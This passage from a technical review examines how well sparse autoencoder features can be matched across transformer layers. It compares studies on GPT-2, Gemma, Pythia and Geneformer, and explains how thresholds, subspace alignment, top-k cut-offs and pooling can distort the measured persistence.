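Keeping the higher score reduces false disappearances but makes false matches more likely, especially since the independent score is already the best of up to 960 candidates. Reporting the two scores separately is more informative. If the transferred score is low and the independent one is high, the feature has probably changed direction, while the reverse suggests that the second SAE failed to learn it.

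### Dictionaries trained to fit together

Recent work trains the dictionaries of neighbouring layers to have simple connections between them. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon et al., 2025) does this with Staircase SAEs, in which each layer uses all the latents of earlier layers and adds a block of new ones. If the first layer has $n$ latents, the second has $2n$ and the third $3n$. The shared latents keep the same encoder and decoder directions, but each layer has its own biases, so it can switch off latents it doesn't need.

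In a small transformer with four layers, 55–75% of the active latents came from earlier blocks. This does not by itself show strong persistence. If each layer used all its available latents equally often, earlier blocks would still supply half of the active latents at the second SAE, 67% at the third, 75% at the fourth and 80% at the fifth. Each layer tended to use latents from its own new block more often than this equal-use baseline predicts.

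Joint training also encourages reuse. Training on later layers can adjust the directions in earlier blocks to fit those later layers, so these latents are not specific to the layer that introduced them. When Fillingham and colleagues trained each block only on the layer that introduced it, the design performed worse than ordinary SAEs.

They compared the designs with a benchmark, also called SCALAR, that measures how many connections between two dictionaries the model needs. The benchmark ranks the connections by estimated importance, keeps only the top $n$, and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. It repeats this for different values of $n$. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections.

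Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by about 60% across feedforward blocks, which are MLP blocks together with their residual connection, and by 63% across whole transformer blocks. Jacobian SAEs, which are trained with a direct penalty on connections, improved it by 8.5% across MLP layers alone. But much of the Staircase advantage may come from dividing the area by the number of possible connections. Dictionaries of $2n$ and $3n$ latents have six times as many possible connections as two of $n$, so the relative score would improve by 67% even if the area doubled. Across feedforward blocks, the area itself was better than that of ordinary SAEs at the first layer and worse at the other three. Fillingham and colleagues themselves warn that inactive latents can improve the relative score.

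Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, let each layer keep its own dictionary but train its latents to predict those of the next layer. Training starts at the output and works backwards, with four steps at each layer:

1. Encode the state before the layer, keeping 32 active latents.
2. Decode them into a prediction of the state after the layer.
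3. Encode this prediction with the next layer's encoder, which is already trained and no longer changes.
4. Compare the result with the latents that the real next state activates, and adjust the current layer's weights to reduce the difference.

Kaneko and colleagues tested the method on eight language models. For each latent, they used the encoder and decoder weights to estimate how strongly it drives every latent at the next layer, then calculated what share of the total went to the five it drives most strongly. They also measured how well a linear regression predicts the next layer's pre-TopK latent scores from the current layer's. The table gives averages over the eight models.

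| Method | Share going to the top five | $R^2$ of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Earlier state copied unchanged | – | 0.32 |
| Direct map from latents to latents | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The direct map is a control that predicts the next layer's latents without passing through the residual stream. It had the most concentrated connections but predicted no better than copying, so concentrated weights alone don't show that the latents correspond. The design with one encoder shared across all the layers and a separate decoder for each layer had an average $R^2$ of 0.28, the lowest of the eight methods in the main comparison.

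Sparse-to-sparse latents also seem to keep their meaning more often. One language model described 50 latents and their strongest successors, and another judged that 72% of the pairs represented the same concept, compared with 48% for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and 2% for random pairs. In one chain in GPT-2 Large, a latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. In another, a latent for speech split into one for content and one for attribution.

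Kaneko and colleagues caution that their measures of correspondence overlap with the training objective, so they rely more on steering and ablation experiments. Their latents gave the largest steering effects in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. This is evidence that the latents are useful for controlling the model, but it doesn't show that the model's features persist.

With the same language models, the share going to the top five rose from 0.22 to 0.54 when the dictionaries were trained to predict one another. Low correspondence between separately trained SAEs may therefore reflect how they were trained, and high correspondence between linked dictionaries may partly result from training them together.

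## How much persists when it is measured

Three studies have counted how many latents have a counterpart at the next layer, and their results range from 2% to more than 95%. All three train a separate dictionary for each layer and use many-to-one matching, in which several latents can share the same counterpart. This gives what *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) calls the one-way match rate. That paper, which compares SAEs before and after some of a model's weights are deleted, prefers a stricter count, which requires two latents to be each other's best match. Since all three studies use the one-way count, the gap in their results must come from the similarity score, the threshold, the model or the dictionaries.

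### Correlated latents in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues used twelve existing SAEs for GPT-2 small, one per layer, each with 24,576 latents. Each SAE reads the residual stream just before its layer, so the SAE for layer 0 reads the token embeddings before any attention or MLP block has acted on them. The researchers ran 10 million tokens through the model and counted a latent as having passed through if its correlation with at least one latent at the next layer was 0.95 or more, and as having disappeared otherwise. They counted a latent as having appeared if no latent at the previous layer correlated with it that strongly.

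By this rule, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the model may build up features in early layers, use them in later layers and then drop them. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a short summary of the project, describes the method as a way to estimate, with little compute, how many of a layer's features are new and how many come from the layer before.

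The estimate depends on a strict threshold, and a latent that splits or merges with another usually counts as having disappeared. Balcells and colleagues suspect that some of the vanished latents split or merged, because they found no sign of them in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct.

Long chains of passed-through latents, such as the one for panic, are therefore probably unusual. If each latent had an independent 50% chance of surviving each of six layers, only 1.6% of layer 0's latents, about 380, would survive all six. To find chains, the researchers linked latents in adjacent layers by their similarity and used an algorithm to find groups with many links among themselves. The simplest groups had one latent per layer, such as a chain starting at layer 6 for the idea of an important moment. Other groups were less tidy, and one combined the names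 "Allen" and "Adams".

Some latents that look new are combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for lamb almost never fires unless two layer-1 latents do, one for animals (particularly sheep) and one for the word "Lamb". This resembles a logical AND, like the Estonia latent, but a true AND would also fire whenever both of its predecessors did, which the necessity score of 0.999 doesn't measure. Other latents resemble a logical OR. A layer-1 latent for web browsers fires nearly every time either of two layer-0 browser latents does, but it may also fire when neither does. Balcells and colleagues give a handful of examples but don't estimate how common such combinations are, so it is unclear how much of the turnover they explain.

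Specialisation explains some of the rest. For example, a layer-5 latent responds to "special" in several contexts, and a related latent in layer 7 responds only to "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. In some groups, a general latent has several successors that fire in mutually exclusive contexts, so possibly none of them reaches a correlation of 0.95 with it.

A higher value on one similarity score can also go with a worse match than a lower value on another. Balcells and colleagues list randomly chosen pairs of latents at various levels of each score. Two latents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.49 have nearly identical explanations, both about seriousness and urgency. Another pair, with a Pearson correlation of 0.60, consists of a latent for sensitive or controversial issues and one for entities related to "MDA" and "ADA". The lists contain only about two pairs per level,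 so this evidence is anecdotal, but it is a reason not to apply a threshold chosen for one score to another.

### Decoder directions in two language models

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues measured persistence by comparing decoder directions instead. They used the same family of SAEs for GPT-2 small and the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which have 16,384 latents per layer. They counted a latent as unmatched if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every decoder vector at the next layer.

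| Layers compared | Unmatched in GPT-2 small | Unmatched in Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later pairs | 30–40% | Under 5% |

Both models have a sharp break in persistence at the start. After that, persistence keeps rising in Gemma, while in GPT-2 it jumps from 13% to 84% and then falls to 60–70%.

The break also comes at a different place in each model, because the SAEs number their layers differently. GPT-2's layer-0 SAE reads the stream before the first layer, while Gemma Scope's reads it after the first layer. The comparison of layers 0 and 1 therefore spans the first layer in GPT-2 but the second in Gemma. Cho and colleagues attribute the break to layer 0 representing each token's identity, before attention moves information between positions. This explanation fits GPT-2 well but Gemma less well, because one attention block has already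 acted before Gemma's layer-0 SAE reads the stream.

The match rate of more than 95% in Gemma's later layers may overstate persistence, because a cosine similarity of 0.3 is a lenient threshold and the Gemma Scope SAEs all started from the same random seed. The shared seed can't explain the low match rate between layers 0 and 1, however, because those SAEs shared it too.

### Alignment between subspaces

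Cho and colleagues also compared the layers with a measure that doesn't match individual latents. Grassmannian alignment, named after the mathematical space whose points are subspaces, measures how closely two subspaces coincide. They calculated it in three steps:

1. For each layer, find the 50 directions along which the decoder vectors vary most. These span a 50-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.
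2. Find the principal angles between the subspaces of two adjacent layers. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the fiftieth.
3. Average the cosines of these angles.

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\cos\theta_i$$

Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular subspaces score 0. Random 50-dimensional subspaces score above 0 because, in a space with a limited number of dimensions, they partly overlap by chance. Their average score in a stream with $n$ dimensions is about $0.85\sqrt{50/n}$, which gives 0.22 for GPT-2 small ($n = 768$) and 0.13 for Gemma-2-2B ($n = 2{,}304$).

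| Layers compared | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Average from layer 5 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| *Random subspaces* | *0.22* | *0.13* |

GPT-2's alignment is barely above chance across its first layer, then jumps to 0.95. The low initial alignment in both models agrees with their match rates. In later layers, Gemma has more matched latents than GPT-2 but much lower alignment.

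A rotation could produce Gemma's combination of results. If a layer turned every decoder direction by 60°, into dimensions outside the old subspace, each latent would have a cosine of 0.5 with its old direction and would therefore match at a threshold of 0.3. The alignment would be 0.5, close to the 0.51 that Cho and colleagues found.

Alignment can also be low when the latents have hardly moved. In a two-dimensional example that keeps one principal direction instead of 50, twelve latents lie along the horizontal axis, half pointing each way, and ten lie along the vertical axis in the same arrangement. The decoder vectors vary most along the horizontal, so that is the principal direction. If one latent from each end of the horizontal axis turns to the vertical, the counts become ten and twelve, and the principal direction becomes vertical. Alignment falls to 0, although every earlier latent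 still has an exact counterpart. Something similar could happen in Gemma if its decoder vectors spread almost evenly over many dimensions, because small changes would then determine which directions are in the top 50.

A higher matching threshold would help distinguish these explanations. If Gemma's latents turn by 60° at each layer, almost none would match at a cosine of 0.7, but most would still match if only the ranking of the principal directions changes.

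GPT-2 has the opposite combination, with an alignment above 0.9 in layers where 30–40% of latents have no match. The alignment covers only 50 principal directions of the 768-dimensional stream, so latents that lie mostly in the other 718 dimensions can change completely without affecting it.

### Which latents persist

Cho and colleagues focused mainly on single-token latents, which fire on one word and its variants. They required the strongest activation to exceed the second strongest by at least 30% of the strongest activation's value, the same word to account for at least 60% of the latent's top 20 activations, and the token to be a complete word. Only 364 latents in GPT-2 small met these criteria, and 331 of those were in layer 0.

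To compare persistence between types, they scored each latent by how many standard deviations its similarity across layers was above that of random pairs. From layer 0 to layer 1, single-token latents averaged 10.7 and all other latents averaged 4.0. Single-token latents also changed direction less between layers 1 and 2. But they are too rare to account for most of the latents that persist. Even if all 331 of them had a match in layer 1, they would make up about a tenth of the roughly 3,200 latents that had one.

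The score of 4.0 for the other latents is weak evidence of persistence if it describes each latent's best match. The highest of 24,576 draws from a normal distribution is typically about four standard deviations above the average, so searching that many unrelated directions could produce a similar score. The scale is also hard to interpret, because two identical directions would score only about 28 against a baseline of random directions in 768 dimensions, yet Cho and colleagues report pairs above 50.

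They suggest that single-token latents keep their direction because a token's identity is fixed, while other latents represent context-dependent combinations that must change as context accumulates. This can't be the full explanation for layer 0 of GPT-2, because the stream there contains only the token and position embeddings, so no latent can depend on the surrounding text. Single-token latents may also keep their direction because their decoder directions lie close to their token's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other latents. The stream carries that embedding forward unless a later block removes it.

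The strongest matches had more similar explanations than the weakest in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, but the gap was smaller in Gemma-2-2B, where average similarity was 0.61 for the strongest matches and 0.32 for the weakest. Wrong explanations probably lower some of these scores. For example, Balcells and colleagues found two latents that both fire on the string "aur" and have a correlation of 0.998, but GPT-3.5 had described one of them as responding to names followed by a country or position.

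### A model of single cells

The lowest persistence rate comes from a model that doesn't process language. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that reads the activity of genes in a cell. Each token is a gene, and the tokens are ordered by how active each gene is in the cell. Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE on each layer's output. Each SAE had 4,608 latents, 32 of which could be active at a time.

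Only 2–3% of latents at any layer had a match at the adjacent layer. Of the latents in layer 0, 2.5% had a match in layer 1, 1.5% in layer 4, 0.2% in layer 8 and none in layer 12. Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological features at every layer instead of carrying them forward.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Cho and colleagues, because the counts from layer 0 use a cosine threshold of 0.7, while theirs use 0.3. The 2–3% for other layers presumably uses 0.7 too. Unrelated directions in Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions would almost never reach 0.7, so even this low rate is well above chance.

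The missing control is a second SAE trained on the same layer. In language models, Paulo and Belrose used a somewhat stricter matching rule with the same threshold and found that two SAEs with different seeds shared only 30–42% of their latents. If the figure for Geneformer were similar, a match rate of 2–3% between layers would mean that most of the directions an SAE can reliably find had changed. If two SAEs for the same Geneformer layer shared only 5% of their latents, about half of the directions an SAE can reliably find would have persisted. Kendiukhov trained each SAE on only a million token positions, so agreement within a layer could plausibly be low.

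The same latents look far more persistent by their activations. Kendiukhov counted how often latents in distant layers fired together, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{both fire})}{P(\text{first fires}) \times P(\text{second fires})}$$

A value above 3 means that two latents fire together more than eight times as often as they would if independent. Between layers 0 and 5, 98.4% of the latents in the earlier layer had at least one partner in the later layer with a value above 3. The figures were 97.4% between layers 5 and 11, and 99.8% between layers 11 and 17.

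The average latent's best value was between 6.6 and 6.8. For two latents that each fire on 0.7% of positions, the average rate in these dictionaries, a value of 6.6 means each fires on about two thirds of the positions where the other does. This would give a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5 across five or six layers.

Many of these links may still be accidental. Each latent's best partner is chosen from thousands of candidates, and Kendiukhov reports no null baseline. Rare latents can score high by chance. Among 500,000 positions, two latents that fire 100 times each would score 5.6 if they fired together only once. Even a real link could connect different features, since genes in the same pathway are often active together. The links suggest that many layer-0 latents have related successors in later layers, but they don't establish that the features are the same.

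Kendiukhov also found that the more persistent latents had less recognisable biological content. About 60% of the layer-0 latents that lasted for three layers or fewer were associated with a known pathway or other database entry, compared with 3.7% of those that lasted for four to ten layers, although the second group contained only about 83 latents. Some of the persistent latents may represent single genes, similar to the single-token latents in GPT-2. These could be meaningful without matching any database entry, because the databases describe groups of genes.

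### What survives a change of measure

The table compares the three studies by how many latents have no match at the next layer.

| Study | Model | Latents per layer | Score | Threshold | Unmatched at the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 24,576 | Activation correlation | 0.95 | Over half, rising to 80% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 24,576 | Decoder cosine | 0.3 | 86.8%, then 16.0%, then 30–40% |
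| Cho and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | Decoder cosine | 0.3 | 82.8%, then 51.9%, then under 5% |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer | 4,608 | Decoder cosine | 0.7 | 97–98% |

The break near the start of the language models is the most robust pattern. It appears in both the match rates and the subspace alignment, though the two measures otherwise often give different results. *Through the Looking Glass*, which fitted linear maps between layers, also found by far the most reshaping at the first layer.

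All of this evidence concerns directions, however. Balcells and colleagues describe higher turnover in late layers but no break at the first, and their panic latent had a correlation of 0.97 across GPT-2's first layer. The first layer may therefore rotate many features without changing when they fire.

Geneformer has no such break, since its match rate is low throughout. Lawson and colleagues didn't find one in Pythia-70M either, where SAEs transferred from layer 0 to layer 1 at least as well as between later neighbouring layers. These results suggest that the break across Gemma's second layer is not universal. They don't rule out a break across the first layer, because in both models the layer-0 SAE is applied to the residual stream after that layer.

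How persistence changes with depth seems to depend more on the model than on the measure. In GPT-2, both correlation and cosine similarity show more turnover in later layers than in some earlier ones. In Gemma, Cho and colleagues found that persistence rises with depth, and *Mechanistic Permutability* reports that matched latents had more similar descriptions in later layers. The models' SAEs also differ, so the contrast may not come from the models themselves.

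The overall persistence rate depends on the measure used. In GPT-2's late layers, about 20% of latents persist at a correlation threshold of 0.95, compared with 60–70% at a cosine threshold of 0.3. In Geneformer, 2.5% of layer-0 latents have a close match in direction one layer later, but 98.4% often fire with some latent five layers later. At a threshold of 0.7, decoder cosine missed 88.0% of the strong causal links that *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* found in Pythia-160M.

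Even with the same measure and model, the rate depends on how researchers train the dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* measured the share of latents in a smaller dictionary that recur in larger ones for the same model, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. Replacing the smaller dictionary with one of the same size that allowed more active latents lowered this share by 9 to 16 percentage points. None of the three studies reports the same-layer comparison that would show how much of the turnover comes from the dictionaries themselves.

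## What top-k sets hide

The three studies in the last section counted latents across whole dictionaries. Researchers who follow one prompt through a model often compare only the k latents that rank highest at each layer by activation or some other score. These top-k sets are easy to read, but the cut-off distorts their overlap even when the latents are fully comparable. The examples below assume that both layers share a dictionary, so the arbitrary numbering of latents doesn't affect the scores.

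### Reordering at the cut-off

Suppose that the same 30 latents are active on a token at two layers. Between the layers, the latents ranked 6 to 10 trade places with those ranked 11 to 15, and nothing else changes. With k = 10, the two sets share five latents and have a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 0.33, although no latent has switched off. Other values of k give very different scores:

| k | Latents shared | Jaccard similarity |
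|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 |

Shuffling all 30 ranks at random would give about 0.2 at k = 10, so 0.33 looks more like disorder than agreement.

This can happen even when the activations barely change. For example, if the top five latents have activations of about 2, the next five about 1.1, the next five about 1.0 and the rest 0.5, swapping the 1.1s with the 1.0s produces the table above. Weighted Jaccard similarity is the sum of the smaller of each latent's two activations, divided by the sum of the larger ones. Here it is 0.96, which reflects how small the change is.

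Another safeguard is to report results for several values of k, as Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) did in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, a study of how to detect texts outside a chosen subject area from the latents active in Gemma 2. At each layer of the 2B model, they computed the Jaccard similarity between the top-k sets of pairs of texts from the same area, using a sample of 1,000 texts. For every k they tried, similarity was lower in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell again towards the end, so the peak doesn't depend on one particular cut-off. It means that texts on the same subject have most in common in the middle layers. It doesn't show that those layers copy more from one layer to the next, since each comparison stays within a layer.

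A fixed k can still cover a larger share of the active latents at some layers than at others. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that *Mechanistic Permutability* used, an average of 141 latents were active at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3. On a typical token, the top ten would cover 7% of the active latents at layer 2 and 17% at layer 3.

Bolik and colleagues provide some evidence that short lists give noisier comparisons between layers. Within each layer, they ranked the members of categories such as birds by the Jaccard similarity between each member's active set and that of the category word. They then compared the rankings from different layers, which requires no matching of latents. The rankings often agreed strongly. In Gemma 3, they typically agreed more for SAEs with 60 to 150 active latents than for sparser ones, which could have as few as 10 to 20. These are complete active sets rather than top-k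 sets, and list length may not be the only cause, because SAEs with more active latents may also be better in other ways.

### A fixed number of places

A top-k set has a fixed size, so new latents can displace old ones that are still active. Suppose ten latents are active at the earlier layer, and at the later layer all ten keep the same activations while three stronger ones become active. The complete active sets share 10 of 13 latents, a Jaccard similarity of 0.77. In the top-10 sets, the three new latents replace three old ones, and the similarity falls to 7/13, or 0.54.

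The cut-off also hides whether the layer added latents or replaced them. For the complete sets, containment is 1 in one direction and 0.77 in the other, which indicates that the layer added latents and removed none. The top-10 sets are the same size, so containment is 0.7 in both directions, as it would be if the layer had replaced three latents with three others.

A TopK SAE applies this limit to the active set itself, so, as Bolik and colleagues point out, it can't switch on a new latent without switching off another. Other SAEs can, and their main experiment tests whether those SAEs do so when the input gains a property. They placed a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel", recorded the latents active on the noun, and then put up to five adjectives in front of it. If latents behave like a list of properties, the noun should keep its original latents, because a yellow shovel is still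 a shovel.

Across 200 nouns and eight language models, adding adjectives typically caused a noun to lose between 20% and 60% of its active SAE latents. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and the loss rate rose by about another 20 percentage points by the fifth. The rate also rose with depth, reaching about 50% in the deeper layers after a single adjective. If the number of active latents stays the same, losses of 20%, 50% and 60% correspond to Jaccard similarities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.25. Most of the SAEs had no fixed number of active latents, so a cap on that number can't be the general explanation for the losses.

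This comparison is between two prompts at one layer, but it shows how much an active set can change when a human reader would say the input has only become more specific. An equally large difference between two layers would therefore be weak evidence that the model had discarded a concept.

### Why the noun lost its latents

A latent can drop out because its activation weakened slightly or because the model removed the feature altogether, and the active set looks the same either way. To distinguish the two cases, Bolik and colleagues examined the pre-activation, the value the encoder computes before the activation function sets some latents to zero. For JumpReLU SAEs, they called a pre-activation near zero if its absolute value was at most the latent's threshold, and negative if it was below that range. For other SAEs, they used 0.1 instead of the latent's threshold.

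Of the lost latents in Gemma 3 270M that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% were near zero on the noun and only a few were negative, so the model had mostly not pushed them strongly in the opposite direction. But the near-zero range extends up to the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a latent that fell from 1.1 to 0.95 and one that fell from 5 to 0 both count as near zero. Only the first loss is an artefact of the cut-off, and this classification can't show how common such losses are.

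Results differed in the other models. In Mistral-7B, almost all of these latents were negative, which Bolik and colleagues interpret as stronger removal. However, Mistral's SAEs use ReLU, so a latent switches off only when its pre-activation is zero or below. If pre-activations in these SAEs are usually much larger than 0.1, even an ordinary drop would make them negative.

In GPT-2 small, neither range contained many of the lost latents. For single-token nouns, the remaining lost latents must have had pre-activations above 0.1, which means they still responded. GPT-2's SAEs use TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of latents, so stronger latents probably took their places. Bolik and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and nouns with several tokens complicate it.

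They also ran each layer's SAE on all the earlier layers to see whether the lost latents had been active there. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% had been, usually on the noun itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was about 40% throughout. These figures may be too high, because an SAE run on a layer it wasn't trained on can activate latents falsely, as the layer-8 SAE of GPT-2 small did at layer 10.

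Two other explanations account for only part of the loss. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over from a general one, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption had similar loss rates. In interference, adding new latent directions can lower the activation of an old one because the directions aren't quite at right angles. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random decoder directions to the noun's activation vector. In some layers, the noun lost about as many latents as it did with real adjectives, but the simulated losses didn't rise with depth as the real ones did.

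A toy model shows that active sets can combine as expected under simpler conditions. Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations by adding known feature directions nearly at right angles to each other, then trained ReLU SAEs on them. They compared the active set for two features together with the union of the sets for each feature alone. In the 50-dimensional version, the Jaccard similarity was typically between 0.8 and 1.0. When the SAE was too narrow for the number of features, the main failure was that some expected latents did not activate. In a 1,000-dimensional version, scores were low for very narrow SAEs but rose sharply as the dictionary size approached the number of features.

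The losses in real models are therefore not inevitable with SAEs. But the toy model was an easy case because its features were independent and equally strong, and no rule limited how many latents could be active. The losses in real models may come from the SAEs or from the models themselves, which might not represent a yellow shovel as "yellow" added to "shovel".

### Choosing what to rank by

A top-k set also depends on the score that ranks the latents. Activation is the usual choice, but some latents normally reach much higher values than others. Take four latents on one token:

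| Latent | Activation | Its usual maximum | Activation as a share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60 | 10% |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 50% |

The top two latents are 1 and 2 when ranked by activation, but 3 and 4 when ranked by activation relative to each latent's maximum. The two sets have a Jaccard similarity of 0, even though they describe the same token at the same layer. Both rankings are valid, but the first favours latents that contribute most to the reconstructed vector, while the second favours latents that are unusually active.

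Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, rank latents by how much their activation changes when a prompt is slightly edited or gains an irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper. They compare choosing the latents with the largest average change to a second rule that does the same, but considers only latents that respond to most versions of the prompt and usually in the same direction.

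They then tested both sets on reworded versions of the same prompts. In Gemma 3 4B, the latents chosen by the stricter rule responded in the expected direction 87.6% of the time, compared with 81.6% for those chosen by size alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 87.1% and 79.4%. Ranking by size therefore selects more latents whose place in the set depends on the wording of the original prompts.

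Mei and Ma also measured how much the chosen latents affected a linear classifier that scores a prompt's safety from its SAE activations. Among latents with similar classifier weights, those the stricter rule selected changed the score by an average of 0.240 in Gemma and 0.370 in Llama, while the others changed it by 0.022 in both. A ranking by weight wouldn't show this difference, because even a latent with a large weight doesn't change the score if its activation stays the same.

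With k = 20, the selected latents accounted for 43.0% of the total contributions to the change for Gemma and 56.2% for Llama, counting increases and decreases alike. About half of what affected the classifier was outside the top 20. Sets chosen for a different kind of prompt change still accounted for 32.6% and 43.5%, about three quarters as much. These results concern a classifier that Mei and Ma trained on the latents, so they don't show what the language model's own later layers use.

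### Latents that are always on

Some latents fire on almost every input and can take up places in every top-k set. If the same four appear in two top-10 sets that otherwise share nothing, the Jaccard similarity is still 4/16, or 0.25. If the sets also share three of their other six latents, the similarity is 0.54, compared with 0.33 for those six alone. These latents raise the scores and reduce the contrast between related and unrelated sets.

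Shaheen and Mendelson remove latents that fire too often on general text before they take the top ten. This removes the permanent latents, but lower-ranked ones take their places. If activations are closer together further down the ranking, these new members are more likely to swap with latents just below the cut-off.

The same problem affects comparisons between the sets of tokens on which latents fire. It may help explain a result in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026). They compared the transformer Pythia-70M with Mamba-130m, a language model that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of using attention. For each of 12,288 Mamba latents, they searched 32,768 Pythia latents for the one with the most similar firing set over 10 million tokens. They concluded that 99.98%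 of the Mamba latents were strongly aligned with a Pythia latent.

The best scores ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411. Nagaraj and colleagues used this range to set their categories, calling a latent aligned if its best score was above 0.35. A cut-off of 0.2 would have made every latent aligned, and 0.42 would have made none aligned. Cut-offs drawn from the observed scores can separate higher scores from lower ones, but they can't establish that any score is high in absolute terms.

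Only three latents fell below 0.35, and Nagaraj and colleagues treat them as evidence of where the two architectures differ. One of the three, which fires on the "External links" heading in Wikipedia articles, scored 0.3415, so it would have counted as aligned with a cut-off of 0.34. They acknowledge that their categories only describe the data, and that random pairs of latents would be a better basis for them.

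By other standards, the alignment is modest. If two latents fire equally often, a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 means each fires on 52% of the tokens where the other does. Even the highest score, 0.411, corresponds to only 58%.

High firing rates could produce such scores without any shared features. If one Pythia latent fired on every token, its Jaccard similarity with each Mamba latent would equal the Mamba latent's firing rate. Mamba latents that fired on 35% to 41% of tokens would then all count as aligned with it. This is speculative, because Nagaraj and colleagues report no firing rates. But it would explain why the scores are so uniform, which would be surprising if the matches were real. When Mendoza-Smith compared two SAEs for the same layer of Pythia-70M, 68% of latents had a best score below 0.1.

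### Pooling and averaging

Researchers often combine the latents from all of a text's tokens into one set, which can hide changes at individual tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens. At the earlier layer, latent A fires on the first token and latent B on the second, and at the later layer, B fires on the first and A on the second. The combined set is {A, B} at both layers, so the Jaccard similarity is 1, even though the similarity at each token is 0.

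The pooling method also affects which latents enter the top-k set. Shaheen and Mendelson average each latent's activation over the text and take the top ten, because they found this more stable than using only the final token. In a text of 100 tokens, a latent that fires once with an activation of 50 averages 0.5, so it ranks below a latent with an activation of 1 on every token. Averaging therefore favours latents for the general subject or style over those for a single word or name.

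Taking the union of all the active sets avoids this bias, but Bolik and colleagues warn that for long texts the union can approach the whole dictionary. Even two random sets of 5,000 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.18. Bolik and colleagues instead match each token in one text with the token in the other that shares the most active latents with it, then average these counts. This keeps information about individual tokens, so they can see which words make two texts similar.

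Averaging over prompts can also hide differences between them. A mean Jaccard similarity of 0.5 could come from prompts that all score about 0.5, or from a mixture in which half score 0.9 and half score 0.1. In the second case, no prompt is close to the average, and the layer may treat two kinds of input very differently. A histogram would show the two groups, while a standard deviation would show only that the scores vary widely.

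Comparing sets one layer at a time also hides which latents tend to follow which. Shaheen and Mendelson recorded every latent that appeared in the top ten for texts from a chosen subject area, then scored new texts by how well their latents fitted this record. On average, the score ranked a text from outside the subject area as more unusual than one from inside it 84% of the time. When they recorded pairs of latents from adjacent layers instead, this rose to 92%. The method doesn't require matching latents between dictionaries, because it only counts which ones occur together. Part of the gain may come from pairs being more specific than single latents, but the result suggests that regular connections between layers can exist even where directly comparing the latents' index numbers would find almost no overlap.

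### Different lists that do the same job

If several components can do the same job, a cut-off may keep one of them in one list and a different one in the next. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studies this in circuits, small parts of a model that can perform a task largely on their own. It lists connections between attention heads and MLP blocks instead of latents, and it keeps those with at least a minimum effect on the output instead of a fixed number k.

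The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Makou and colleagues used random words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, plus a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they drew three text samples and extracted a circuit for each sample in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The extraction algorithm goes through the model's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output.

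The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between circuits. The last column takes the connections that appeared for only one condition and compares how much they improved accuracy on the other conditions with how much they improved it on that one.

| Model | Same condition, different sample | Different conditions | Benefit to other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
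| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

A similarity of 0.37 is far above the chance level of about 0.014 for circuits of this size, but two circuits with that similarity share only about 54% of their connections. Most of the difference between the largest model's circuits for rare and common words came from repeating the extraction, since two circuits for the same kind of word were hardly more similar (first column). The difference is therefore not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words by partly different mechanisms.

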